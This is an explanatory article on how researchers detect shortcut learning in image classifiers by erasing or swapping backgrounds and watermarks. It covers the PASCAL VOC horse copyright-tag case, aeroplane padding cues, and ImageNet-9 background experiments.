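# Testing image classifiers for shortcuts by removing or replacing backgrounds and watermarks

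## What is a shortcut, and how can editing a picture reveal one?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow", "dog" or "fish". Developers train it on a large collection of labelled photographs and judge it by its accuracy, the share of new photographs it labels correctly. A classifier can be highly accurate without recognising the object. If most cows in the collection stand on grass, a program that detects grass will label most cow pictures correctly, but it will fail on a cow on a beach. Researchers edit pictures to find out whether a classifier relies on the object or something else in the picture. They erase the cow, replace the meadow with a street, or add or remove a watermark, and record how the label changes.

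### What a classifier learns

Most current classifiers are neural networks, which use a long series of arithmetic operations to turn a picture's pixel values into a score for each label. The label with the highest score is the answer. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the many adjustable numbers in this arithmetic, picture by picture, so that the right label scores higher. Nothing in this procedure specifies what a cow is. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues point out in *Noise or Signal* (2020) that any regularity that links pictures to labels and carries over to new pictures can raise accuracy. If cows usually appear on grass, for example, the classifier can use the grass to identify them. In this research, the foreground means the pixels that show the labelled object, and the background means the rest of the picture.

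A spurious cue is a feature of the picture that correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of the object. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces such cues to two origins. Some come from the world, because ducks spend more time on water than pheasants do, and even a perfectly representative sample of bird photographs would link water to waterbirds. Others come from how people collected the pictures, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The copyright text in the corner of many horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, an older test collection, is an example of the second kind.

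Whether a cue is spurious depends on the task, not on how strongly the cue correlates with the label. If the task is to recognise birds, a water background is spurious even if it matches the label in every training picture. The water would be relevant, and the bird spurious, if the task were to recognise habitats.

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and fails when that cue no longer correlates with the label. Networks often learn shortcuts even when the object alone would be enough to predict the label. One common explanation is that training favors whatever is easiest to learn, and a patch of blue is easier to learn than the shape of a beak. Another is that the cue may be more reliable than the object in the training data. A bird can be turned away, hidden or blurred, while the water behind it looks much the same from one picture to the next.

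### Why a high test score does not settle the matter

Developers usually split a collection of pictures at random into a training set and a test set. Testing on separate pictures can reveal that a program has merely memorised its training pictures, but not that it relies on a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same accidental patterns in both sets.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, show this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network can solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three work well on test pictures with the same layout, so a high score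 does not establish which one the network uses. When the experimenters moved the stars and moons to other positions, accuracy dropped to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had used position. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have learned this shortcut.

Moving the stars creates a distribution shift, meaning that the test pictures differ from the pictures the model was trained on. A shift can tell two rules apart only if it breaks the link that one of them relies on. Giving each star and moon a random size would have made the pixel-counting rule fail, but the position rule would still have worked.

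The network with the highest score on an ordinary test can even be the one that does worst when the shortcut stops working. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, pasted small pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and added a cue to each picture: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background that matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole picture. They varied the strength of the link between cue and label from 0.5 to 0.95, on a scale where 0.1 amounts to random pairing. As the link grew stronger, the network's accuracy rose on the ordinary test, where the pictures had the same link, and fell on test pictures with random cues. The fall was steepest for the square and the colour cast.

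### Three questions for an edited picture

A Clever Hans predictor is a classifier that is right on the test set for the wrong reason. The name comes from a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with his hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse began to tap when the questioner bent forward and stopped when the questioner unknowingly jerked their head up slightly. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply the name to a competition-winning classifier that recognised boats by the water around them and trains by the rails.

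Pfungst's experiments are still a good model for the tests on pictures, because he tested three questions about the horse separately and answered each one.

One way to test for a shortcut is to check whether the cue is enough by itself to produce the response. The horse Hans started tapping when a person stooped slightly, whether or not anyone had asked him a question, and lowering only the head was enough in 29 of 30 tests. With a classifier, the experimenter erases the object and leaves everything else, producing a background-only image. If the classifier still names the missing object more often than it would by guessing, the background carries information about the label and the classifier has learned to use it.

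To test whether Hans needed to see the questioner, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. In the 35 tests where Hans certainly could not see the questioner, he answered correctly twice, or 6% of the time. In 56 tests where he wore the blinders but could still see the questioner, he answered correctly 89% of the time, which rules out discomfort from the blinders as the cause of the failures. The equivalent test for an image classifier is to erase the suspected cue from a picture, leave the object alone, and see whether accuracy falls.

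*Does the cue win against the object?* Pfungst told Hans to tap 13 and stayed bent over until the count reached 20. Hans tapped 20. Asked for the sum of 3 and 4, with the signal held back until 14, he tapped 14. For pictures, the usual method is a composite, an object cut from one photograph and pasted onto the background of another. *Waterbirds*, a standard test collection, consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to swap the two. Let *F* be the picture of the bird, *B* the new background, and *A* a mask that equals 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. The edited picture is then

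*A* × *F* + (1 − *A*) × *B*,

computed pixel by pixel. The bird's own pixels stay exactly as they were, while a land scene gives way to a water scene or the reverse. Conflicts do not have to involve backgrounds. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label as an elephant.

These three measurements do not all capture the same quantity, "reliance on the background", as a hypothetical classifier shows. It distinguishes ten kinds of animal, each with its typical surroundings, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. It uses an animal's shape when the shape is visible and the background when it isn't.

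| Test pictures | Question | Accuracy (invented) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | | 95% | |
| Animal erased, background left | Is the background enough? | 60% | Yes, for a fair guess |
| Background erased, animal left | Is the background needed? | 95% | No |
| Animal on another animal's background | Does the background win? | 95% | No |

A researcher who ran only the test with the erased animal would correctly report that the classifier gets 60% right from backgrounds alone. But that result is a poor guide to how the classifier handles pictures with an animal in them, where the background never changes its answer. Part of the problem is that the classifier has to return some label. For an empty meadow, with no option to answer "nothing", "cow" is a reasonable answer. Geirhos and colleagues ask that a good test under distribution shift have a well-defined intended solution,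 and a picture without its object arguably has none. The 60% is still useful to know because, if fog or a fence hides most of the animal, this classifier will fall back on its guess from the background and is then likely to mislabel a cow on a beach.

Tests on real networks seldom give such clear-cut results. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used type of network, to sort pictures into nine broad classes, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The network labelled 96.3% of the unedited pictures correctly, and 43.6% of those in which background texture covered the object. When the object was visible, accuracy was 89.9% on a background from the object's own class and 75.6% on one from a random class. So this network could often identify the class from the background alone, and the background also affected a fair number of its answers when the object was visible.

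How much a cue matters depends on how reliable it was in training. Dembinsky and colleagues measured this by subtracting accuracy on pictures that showed only the planted cue from accuracy on pictures that showed only the object, so a positive score means accuracy was higher with the object. With the coloured square, accuracy was higher for the cue at every level of reliability they tried. With matching backgrounds, accuracy was mostly higher for the object when the cue was less reliable, but this advantage shrank as the cue became more reliable.

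### Ways to remove part of a picture

Before any of these tests, the experimenter has to decide which pixels belong to the object. Some use a rectangular box around it, others an outline traced by hand or by software. There are then several ways to get rid of what lies inside the region, or outside it:

- **Fill:** paint the region black, grey or some average colour.
- **Blur:** smear the region until its details disappear.
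- **Tiling:** cover the object with repeated pieces of the background around it.
- **Inpainting:** have a program, usually a generative model, fill the gap with plausible content, such as more grass.
- **Pasting:** put the object on a background from another photograph.

The choice of edit affects what a result can mean. Black fill removes the cue but leaves a picture unlike a real photograph. Pasting the object onto another background looks more natural but introduces new cues. These are useful for testing whether the classifier follows the object or the background when they conflict, but they interfere with testing whether it needs the original cue. Many experimenters therefore use more than one kind of edit. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide* (2026), for example, reports accuracy with plain-colour backgrounds, with textured ones and with the background removed. The details of pasting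 also matter. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) keeps every pasted object the same size, so that a change in the label cannot come from a change in scale.

Removing the background doesn't fully remove a cue such as a colour cast, which covers the object too. When Dembinsky and colleagues trained networks on pictures showing only the object, this worked less well against the colour cast than against the coloured square, which was removed entirely with the background.

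All these edits make the picture unusual, so the label may change because of the hole, the hard edge or the odd pairing rather than the loss of the cue. When a mask causes the error, researchers call it missingness bias. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes a network that correctly labelled the background of a picture "spider web" after inpainting had removed the spider, then switched to "garden spider" when the experimenters laid a blank mask over the same spider-free picture.

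## What did the horse photographs with source tags show?

One well-known Clever Hans predictor recognised some horse pictures by a line of copyright text in the corner. It had learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object in everyday scenes, which researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. The organisers gathered the photographs automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where, as Samek and Müller explain, horse pictures very often carried a watermark. About a fifth of the collection's horse pictures have such a source tag, at the bottom or bottom left. The tag appears in both the training set and the test set, so a classifier that used it scored higher on the test.

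Bach (who now publishes as Lapuschkin), Montavon and colleagues described the problem in *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), after a map of one classifier's evidence drew their attention to the corner of a horse picture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) added more edited pictures and a search for similar shortcuts in all 20 classes.

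### Two classifiers with almost the same score on horses

Both papers compare a neural network with an older kind of program, a Fisher vector classifier. The older program summarises a picture's small-scale texture and edges as a long list of numbers:

1. It shrinks the picture until no side is longer than 480 pixels and discards the colour.
2. It covers the picture with tens of thousands of small overlapping patches. For each patch it computes a SIFT descriptor, 128 numbers that record the strength and direction of the edges there, and compresses these to 80.
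3. It compares each patch with 256 typical kinds of patch. These come from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes all the patches in the training pictures as 256 overlapping clusters. For each cluster, the program records how strongly the picture's patches belong to it, how far they lie from its centre and how widely they spread.
4. It repeats this summary for eight areas: the whole picture, three strips and four quarters. This division is called a spatial pyramid.
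5. A linear support vector machine multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. There is a separate set of weights for each of the 20 classes, and a positive total for "horse" means that the program reports a horse.

With 80 numbers per patch and 256 clusters, each area yields 256 × (1 + 2 × 80) = 41,216 numbers, or about 330,000 for the whole picture. Some of these numbers describe only the bottom left quarter. If a certain kind of edge in that quarter is associated with horses in the training pictures, the program can give it a large weight there and ignore the same edge elsewhere.

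The neural network had already learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a far larger collection, into 1,000 classes. The researchers fine-tuned it by replacing its last layer with one that had 20 outputs and continuing the training on the later 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC.

They compared the two programs by average precision, which measures how well a program ranks pictures. To compute it for horses, one sorts the test pictures from highest to lowest "horse" score. At each real horse picture, one calculates the share of pictures up to that point that show horses, and then averages these shares. A ranking that puts every horse picture ahead of all the others scores 100%.

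| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

The network scored much higher overall, but on horses the two classifiers were only about one point apart. These scores give no indication that they recognised horses in different ways.

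### How a heatmap divides the credit

The difference came to light through layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that gives each pixel a share of the credit for a prediction. The method starts from the classifier's output score and works backwards. At each step it divides the credit, or relevance, of a unit among that unit's inputs in proportion to what each of them contributed. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 8 and two inputs, which contributed 3 and 1 to its value. The inputs then receive 6 and 2. In general, if *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of input *i* to unit *j*, the relevance of input *i* is

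*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ.

The total relevance stays constant on the way to the pixels, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the output score. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class, and negative relevance as evidence against it. Colouring each pixel by its relevance produces a heatmap.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the sum is only approximate because Bach and colleagues added a constant to the denominator. Without it, positive and negative contributions may nearly cancel out, and dividing by a total close to zero would produce enormous relevances. They kept this version because it did best in a test of the heatmaps, in which they replaced the patches with the highest relevance first and measured how fast the score fell. The score fell faster than when they replaced patches in random order, so the heatmaps carry information about what the classifier uses.

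For this test, the researchers replaced the descriptors inside the program and left the pixels unchanged. They drew the replacements from the Gaussian mixture model to keep the altered input close to real data. They note that a blurred region can look like sky or water and so add evidence for "aeroplane" or "boat", while random colours create sharp edges that suggest other objects. Their edits of the source tag did change the pixels.

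Since the PASCAL VOC pictures come with a rectangular box around each object, the researchers could also measure how much a classifier draws on the surroundings. Their outside-inside ratio is

*μ* = (mean positive relevance outside the box) / (mean positive relevance inside the box).

A value of 1 means that pixels with positive relevance have the same average relevance outside the box as inside it. Higher values suggest that the classifier relies more on the background, and lower values suggest that it relies more on the object. The measure is rough, because the box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle also contains a lot of sky.

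The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher vector classifier than for the network. It was especially high for boats and aeroplanes. Neither paper singles out "horse" as an extreme case, perhaps because a small tag in one picture out of five makes little difference to the average for a whole class. The difference was much clearer in the heatmaps of a single tagged picture, where almost all the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on the tag in the bottom left corner, while the network's lay on the horse and rider.

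### Cutting the tag out and pasting it in

A heatmap divides a classifier's score among the parts of a picture. It does not directly show what the score would have been without the tag, so the researchers edited the pictures.

Removing the tag from a horse picture, with the horse itself untouched, made the Fisher vector classifier stop reporting a horse but hardly changed the network's prediction. Bach and colleagues write that the Fisher vector heatmap changed completely, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the relevance on the tag vanished and the rest stayed as it was. The later description fits a classifier that simply adds up evidence from different places and has lost one large piece of it.

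Lapuschkin and colleagues also placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse. When they added the source tag to the same picture, the classifier detected one.

Removing the tag from the horse picture lowered the "horse" score, and pasting a tag onto a car picture raised it. A bad reaction to retouched pictures might explain the first result, but it would give no reason to expect the second. In the terms of Pfungst's experiments, the classifier needed the cue to recognise the horse, and the cue was enough to produce the same response to a car picture that contained no horse.

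Other explanations are possible. The car picture was already a composite before anyone added the tag, and its meadow may have brought the score close to the threshold, because horses often stand on grass. The same tag might not have pushed the score over the threshold for a car in a city street. The papers also don't describe pasting different text of the same size into the same corner, so the classifier may respond to any small lettering there. That would still be a shortcut, but a broader one. A later section covers such matched controls.

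The main text of the 2019 paper also describes the car result more strongly than the appendix supports. It describes the prediction as changing "from 'car' to 'horse'". But the Fisher vector classifier has 20 separate detectors, each with a yes-or-no output for its own class, and the appendix gives only the horse detector's output, which changed from no to yes. The car detector's output may have stayed yes.

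### How many horse pictures depend on the tag?

Neither paper reports what happens when the tag is removed from all the tagged horse pictures, or when it is added to many pictures without horses. The published edits of the tag are individual examples, which show that the tag can determine the classifier's answer but not how often it does.

Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the unedited horse photographs in the test set into those with a source tag and those without, then compared the share of each group that the classifiers detected. The Fisher vector classifier detected a considerably larger share of the tagged horses, while the tag made little difference to the neural network. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numbers.

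Comparing tagged and untagged photographs covers many pictures, but it cannot isolate the tag's effect, because the tagged photographs come from the same horse-themed website and may be alike in other ways, such as the horse's size or pose. The network performed similarly on both groups, which suggests that the tagged pictures were not much easier in general. They could still have been easier for a program that works with texture and edges.

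This kind of comparison can wrongly suggest that two classifiers use the same cue. In the paper, both classifiers did better on pictures with show-jumping hurdles, but the heatmaps highlighted the hurdles for the Fisher vector classifier and the jumping horse and the rider's knees for the network. Photographers tend to take such pictures from the front, so the horse appears tall and narrow, and this pose often appears with a hurdle.

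Four fifths of the horse pictures have no tag, which also limits how much the tag can explain. A program that detected the tag and otherwise guessed at random would rank the tagged horses first and scatter the rest through the list, so its average precision would be far below the 80.45% that the Fisher vector classifier achieved. The classifier must therefore have had other ways to recognise most of the horses. Samek and Müller's summary that it recognised horses by the presence of a copyright watermark is true of some pictures but too strong for the class as a whole.

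Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for these other ways with a method they call spectral relevance analysis, which sorts heatmaps into groups. They computed a heatmap for every horse picture in the test set, shrank each one to a grid of 20 by 20 values and linked it to the heatmaps most similar to it. To find out whether the resulting network falls into separate clumps, they put the links into a matrix called a graph Laplacian and calculated its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that summarise its structure. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate clumps. Real data rarely separate so cleanly, so one looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

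For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the jumps came after the third and fourth values. The researchers then inspected the groups and identified four strategies:

- a horse with its rider
- a source tag in an upright picture
- hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping
- a source tag in a wide picture

Two of the four groups involve the same tag, which appears in a different place on the 20 by 20 grid when the picture has a different shape. The same analysis of the network's heatmaps, or of the photographs themselves, gave a single connected group. The separate groups appeared only in the evidence that the Fisher vector classifier used, so they were not just a result of tagged photographs looking alike. This makes it much less likely that the edited examples were rare exceptions, although grouping heatmaps does not measure how many answers would change without the tag.

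### Boats without water

The Fisher vector classifier also relied on the water around boats, which is a cue from the world and not, like the source tag, an accident of how people collected the pictures. Its heatmaps for "boat" put most of the positive relevance on the water in the lower part of the picture. Boats in front of the water often received negative relevance, apparently because they hid it. So did a person who blocked the water, even though almost a third of the boat pictures in the collection also show a person.

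The researchers also showed both classifiers an unedited picture of a shipwreck lying on land. The Fisher vector classifier found strong evidence against "boat" and reported an aeroplane instead, while the network still found evidence for a boat in the outline of the wreck. This is a single picture, and a wreck may differ from the boats in the training set in more than its surroundings, but the result agrees with the heatmaps. The network's average precision for "boat" was about six points higher than the Fisher vector classifier's, which gives little indication that the two would differ this much on land.

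### Why did the network ignore the tag?

Bach and colleagues attributed the contrast largely to the classifiers themselves. They thought the Fisher vector classifier made up for its lack of depth by using context, while the network could model an object's shape and did not need the copyright text. The comparison cannot establish this, because the two classifiers also differed in several other ways.

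The Fisher vector classifier and the network were trained on different pictures. The Fisher vector classifier used only the training part of VOC 2007, a small collection in which a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag. The network was fine-tuned on VOC 2012, and neither paper reports how many horse pictures in that edition have a tag. Before that, it was trained on ImageNet, which has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel", a type of horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues consider this earlier training an important reason why the network responded to the animals and not to the peculiarities of PASCAL VOC.

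The tag may also have been hard for the network to detect. The Fisher vector classifier worked on pictures up to 480 pixels long. For the network, the researchers shrank the longest side to 256 pixels and then computed the heatmaps from only the central 227 by 227 pixels. Small lettering at the edge of a photograph could become illegible or fall outside the crop. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that classifiers are unlikely to use the web addresses and dates printed in the corners of some ImageNet pictures, because the usual cropping cuts them off. If the source tag was also cut off, the network's lack of response to its removal is little evidence of how the network would respond to a visible cue.

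Later work suggests that neural networks can learn to use the tag. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) used the VOC 2007 horse pictures again, sampling many versions of a neural network with slightly different weights and computing a heatmap for each. In two of the pictures, the tag counted strongly towards "horse" in 95% of the sampled heatmaps, so the effect did not depend on one particular set of weights.

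Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, found the same cue in a different task. They trained an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal examples look like and gives a high score to anything else. ImageNet pictures were the normal examples and PASCAL VOC horses were the anomalies. In several examples the detector's heatmaps highlighted the watermark in the lower left corner, and in others they highlighted bars, grids and fences. They should have highlighted the animals if the detector had learned what distinguishes a horse.

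The detector outputs a coarse grid of values, one for each region of the picture, and adds them up to get the anomaly score. A high value on the watermark is therefore part of the score, so this result does not depend on using relevance propagation to calculate each region's contribution afterwards.

Together, these studies suggest that the shortcut is not limited to Fisher vector classifiers. But they show example heatmaps rather than edited pictures, so they add no evidence about how a model's answer changes when the tag is removed. Klaus-Robert Müller is an author of the anomaly detector study and of the 2015 and 2019 papers, so that study is also not fully independent of the original work.

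### A shortcut in the network's aeroplanes

The network had its own shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels along its edge until it was square. This added smooth blue strips above and below a wide photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky. Spectral relevance analysis found a small group of aeroplane pictures in which the network relied heavily on these strips. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

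They tested the suspicion by filling the strips in different ways and recording the average change in the "aeroplane" score compared with the usual padding:

- **Mirroring:** continue the picture with its own reflection, which can repeat clouds or other details.
- **Sky blue:** fill the strips with a single blue taken from a test picture.
- **Random colour:** fill them with one colour chosen at random.
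- **Random noise:** give every pixel in the strips a random value.

They also tried cropping the photograph to a square, which removes the strips but enlarges the centre and cuts off part of the scene.

Across all the aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average score. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than a single random colour or cropping did. This pattern fits a network that associates aeroplanes with smooth, sky-coloured borders.

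The researchers repeated the experiment with all the test pictures without an aeroplane label. Noise, mirroring and cropping again lowered the "aeroplane" score, but strips of a suitable plain colour raised it. The effect was larger in the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, where the strips lie above and below the scene, than in the roughly 900 upright ones, where they lie at the sides. This matches the heatmaps of real aeroplane pictures, which assign more credit to the top and bottom edges than to the left and right.

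The aeroplane test is much better evidence than the edits of the source tag, because it covers whole groups of pictures and compares several fillings of the same strips. Noise and sky blue change the same area, so the size of the edit cannot explain why their effects differ. Noise does add fine detail that no sky contains, and part of the drop it causes could be a reaction to that unfamiliar detail. The rise in pictures without aeroplanes is harder to explain this way, because there is no particular reason why unusual borders alone would make the network detect more aeroplanes.

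The experiment measures average scores, not how many answers changed. The network's outside-inside ratio for aeroplanes was also low, and Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the borders helped the network but were not its main evidence. They expect that the network would often falsely report aeroplanes if connected to a camera pointed at the sky, but they did not test this.

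## Can a classifier name an object that has been erased?

A source tag appears on only some pictures of one class, but nearly every photograph has a background. Researchers have measured how well backgrounds predict labels in general by erasing the objects from thousands of pictures and counting how often a network still gives the right label.

### AlexNet without the objects

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, did this with ImageNet and AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012. ImageNet comes with boxes around the labelled objects in 544,539 of its 1.3 million training pictures and in all 50,000 pictures that the researchers used for testing. From these they made two edited collections:

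- **Backgrounds:** They painted the inside of every box black. For training they dropped the pictures in which the object took up more than half the area, which left 289,031. For testing they kept all 50,000, including some that were almost entirely black.
- **Objects:** They cropped each picture to the smallest rectangle that held all its boxes, and blacked out whatever lay between the boxes.

They trained one AlexNet on each collection and another on the unedited photographs, then tested every network on every kind of picture. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

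| Trained on | Unedited pictures | Objects | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pictures | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
| Objects | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
| Backgrounds | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |

The network trained on backgrounds named the missing object in 14.41% of the pictures, and its five highest-scoring labels included the right one in 29.62%. Backgrounds probably reveal more about the object than these figures suggest, because the test included the nearly black pictures and the network did better when the erased object was small.

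The ordinary AlexNet got only 3.83% of the same pictures right, but this does not show that it had learned little about backgrounds. A network can score low on an unfamiliar kind of picture even when it has the relevant knowledge. The network trained on backgrounds could use them, and unedited photographs contain the same backgrounds, yet it got only 4.26% of those photographs right (bottom row of the table). The black rectangles may have confused the ordinary AlexNet in the same way, which would be a case of missingness bias.

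Zhu and colleagues also gave the task to people. Few people can remember 1,000 labels, so the researchers merged the classes into 127 broader ones and recruited volunteers who knew them. The volunteers saw 256 pictures, spending about two minutes on each and giving up to five answers. The table compares their scores with those of networks trained on the same kind of picture, with the five-answer scores in brackets.

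| Pictures | AlexNet | People |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 75.32% (93.87%) | 81.25% (95.83%) |
| Backgrounds | 41.65% (73.79%) | 18.36% (39.84%) |

With 256 pictures, chance can move a score by about five points in either direction. People outscored the network on objects by only slightly more than that, but the network outscored people on backgrounds by far too much for chance to explain.

The experiment shows that backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the missing object that people don't pick up without training. It doesn't establish Zhu and colleagues' broader conclusion that networks put more emphasis on context than people do, because AlexNet had trained on 289,031 blacked-out pictures and the paper mentions no such training for the volunteers. The ordinary AlexNet, which like the volunteers had learned from complete pictures, would have been a fairer comparison, but the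 127-class test doesn't include it.

### How ImageNet-9 separates object and background

Xiao and colleagues argue that large black rectangles introduce their own biases. In 2020 they built ImageNet-9, which contains several edited versions of each picture. Researchers can use it to compare ways of removing the object, or to change the background while keeping the object.

ImageNet's classes follow WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. Xiao and colleagues used the tree to group 370 of the 1,000 classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They chose broad classes because too few pictures had bounding boxes to build a test with the original ones. Each of the nine has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures.

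Every picture has exactly one box. For some versions a box is too crude, so the researchers used GrabCut, a program that traces the object's outline. They discarded pictures on which GrabCut failed. For the background-only versions, they also discarded pictures whose box filled more than 90% of the picture.

They then cleaned the test pictures by hand, but not the training pictures. They removed outlines that missed the object or included a lot of background. They also removed background-only pictures that still showed a member of the class, for instance when only one of two dogs had a box.

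| Version | Object | Background | Edge of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept | Kept | |
| Only-BG-B | Black | Kept | Box |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with tiles of background | Kept | Box |
| No-FG | Black | Kept | Outline |
| Only-FG | Kept | Black | Outline |
| Mixed-Same | Kept | From another picture of the same class | Outline |
| Mixed-Rand | Kept | From a picture of a random class | Outline |
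| Mixed-Next | Kept | From the next class on a fixed list | Outline |

The three mixed versions are composites, and the next section covers their results. The researchers also built a larger training set, IN-9L, from all the ImageNet pictures in the 370 classes, with or without a bounding box. It has about four times as many pictures as the basic set.

### Scores on pictures without objects

Xiao and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on each of the three background-only versions, where guessing would again score 11%.

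| Trained on | Tested on the same version | Tested on unedited pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B (black box) | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| Only-BG-T (tiled box) | 50.3% | 49.1% |
| No-FG (black outline) | 70.9% | 48.9% |

The paper summarizes these results as "around 40-50%", which fits only the right-hand column. In a blog post, Xiao and colleagues call this experiment a sanity check. It confirms that a network can learn to label photographs from backgrounds alone, the first step before asking whether ordinary networks do.

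They then tested networks trained on complete photographs. On the tiled version, the five networks trained on IN-9L scored between 41.5% and 45.7%. Five networks trained on the whole of ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, scored only 11.9% to 20.7%. Two designs appear in both groups, so the networks' structure cannot explain the difference. The ResNet-50 from the first section, trained on IN-9L, scored 43.6%, while Xiao and colleagues report 17.8% for one trained on ImageNet. A wider version of the same network scored 45.1% when trained on IN-9L and 20.7% when trained on ImageNet.

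### Why does the training set make such a difference?

One plausible reason is that backgrounds are more useful for classifying images in IN-9L than in ImageNet. A lawn helps a network tell a dog from a fish, and IN-9L requires only broad distinctions like this. ImageNet divides dogs into 116 narrower classes, and a lawn does not help tell these apart because many of them appear on the same lawns and sofas. The animal's own features are therefore more useful to a network trained on ImageNet.

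Xiao and colleagues tested this idea on 144 ImageNet classes, 16 from each of the nine groups. They trained networks on the same pictures with 144, 72, 36, 18 or 9 labels, then measured how much accuracy each network lost on composites when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. The loss was 13.3 points with 144 labels, 2.3 points less than with nine. Finer labels therefore helped, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between the two groups of networks.

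The number of training pictures does not explain it either, and the researchers leave the question open. In a second experiment, more training pictures raised overall accuracy but barely changed the drop in accuracy on random backgrounds. They also made little difference on the tiled version, where a ResNet-50 trained on the basic set got 40.5% right and one trained on IN-9L, which is four times as large, got 43.6%.

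The available labels may be part of the answer. A network trained on IN-9L has to choose one of nine labels, but a network trained on ImageNet also has 630 labels outside the nine groups, including "coral reef". Once a fish is erased from a picture of a reef, "coral reef" correctly describes what remains. Assuming the test counts this answer as an error, it penalises the ImageNet network for a correct answer, while the IN-9L network has no better option than "fish". The experiment with 144 labels could not detect this effect, because all 144 belonged to the nine groups.

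The extra labels also lower the score expected from guessing. A program that picked one of the 1,000 labels at random would land in the right group about 4% of the time (370 ÷ 9 ÷ 1,000). Even the weakest ImageNet network, at 11.9%, is therefore well above chance, although its score looks like guessing next to the usual chance figure of 11%.

Multimodal language models answer in words, so they can report that an object is missing instead of having to name one. Even so, *SpurLens* (2025) found that they reported absent objects at least three times as often when the picture contained a spurious cue for the object. Forced choice can inflate a background-only score, but it is not the only reason models name objects that aren't there.

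### What the erased region still reveals

An image can still contain information about an object after the object's pixels are erased. A black area with the outline of a bird still looks like a bird. A black box hides the outline but shows how large the object was and whether it was tall or wide, and size alone gives some information about the class.

One can estimate how much this matters by testing networks that could not have learned to link backgrounds with labels. Xiao and colleagues trained one such network on objects against black and another on objects against random backgrounds. If the backgrounds were the only clue to the label in the background-only pictures, both networks should score about 11% on them, the rate expected from guessing.

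| Trained on | Black box | Tiled box | Black outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on black (Only-FG) | 23.6% | 22.6% | 27.9% |
| Objects on random backgrounds (Mixed-Rand) | 15.3% | 14.6% | 26.7% |
| Unedited pictures (IN-9L) | 34.0% | 43.6% | 55.8% |

The network trained on objects against black was right about 23% of the time on both kinds of box. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the box's size, which apparently remains visible even when tiles cover the box. They suggest the network trained on random backgrounds scored only about 15% because an object's size is harder to measure, and so harder to learn from, when scenery surrounds it.

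Some of the 23% may also come from real knowledge of backgrounds. Nobody cleaned the training pictures by hand, so some of the cut-out objects must have kept scraps of their original surroundings, such as a fringe of grass around a dog. A network could have learned from these scraps that grass goes with dogs. In that case, the leak through the size of the box is smaller than it seems. The same could be true of AlexNet in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. It got 1.44% of the backgrounds right, 14 times the rate of guessing, after training only on rectangular crops of objects, which also contained some background.

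The outline reveals more than the box. The network trained on random backgrounds improved from 15.3% with the box to 26.7% with the outline. That network barely used backgrounds, so the 11-point gain probably comes from the silhouette. For the network trained on IN-9L, the difference was 22 points, although the paper's text puts it at about 13. Some of the 22 points may come from the background, because an outline leaves more of it in view than a box does.

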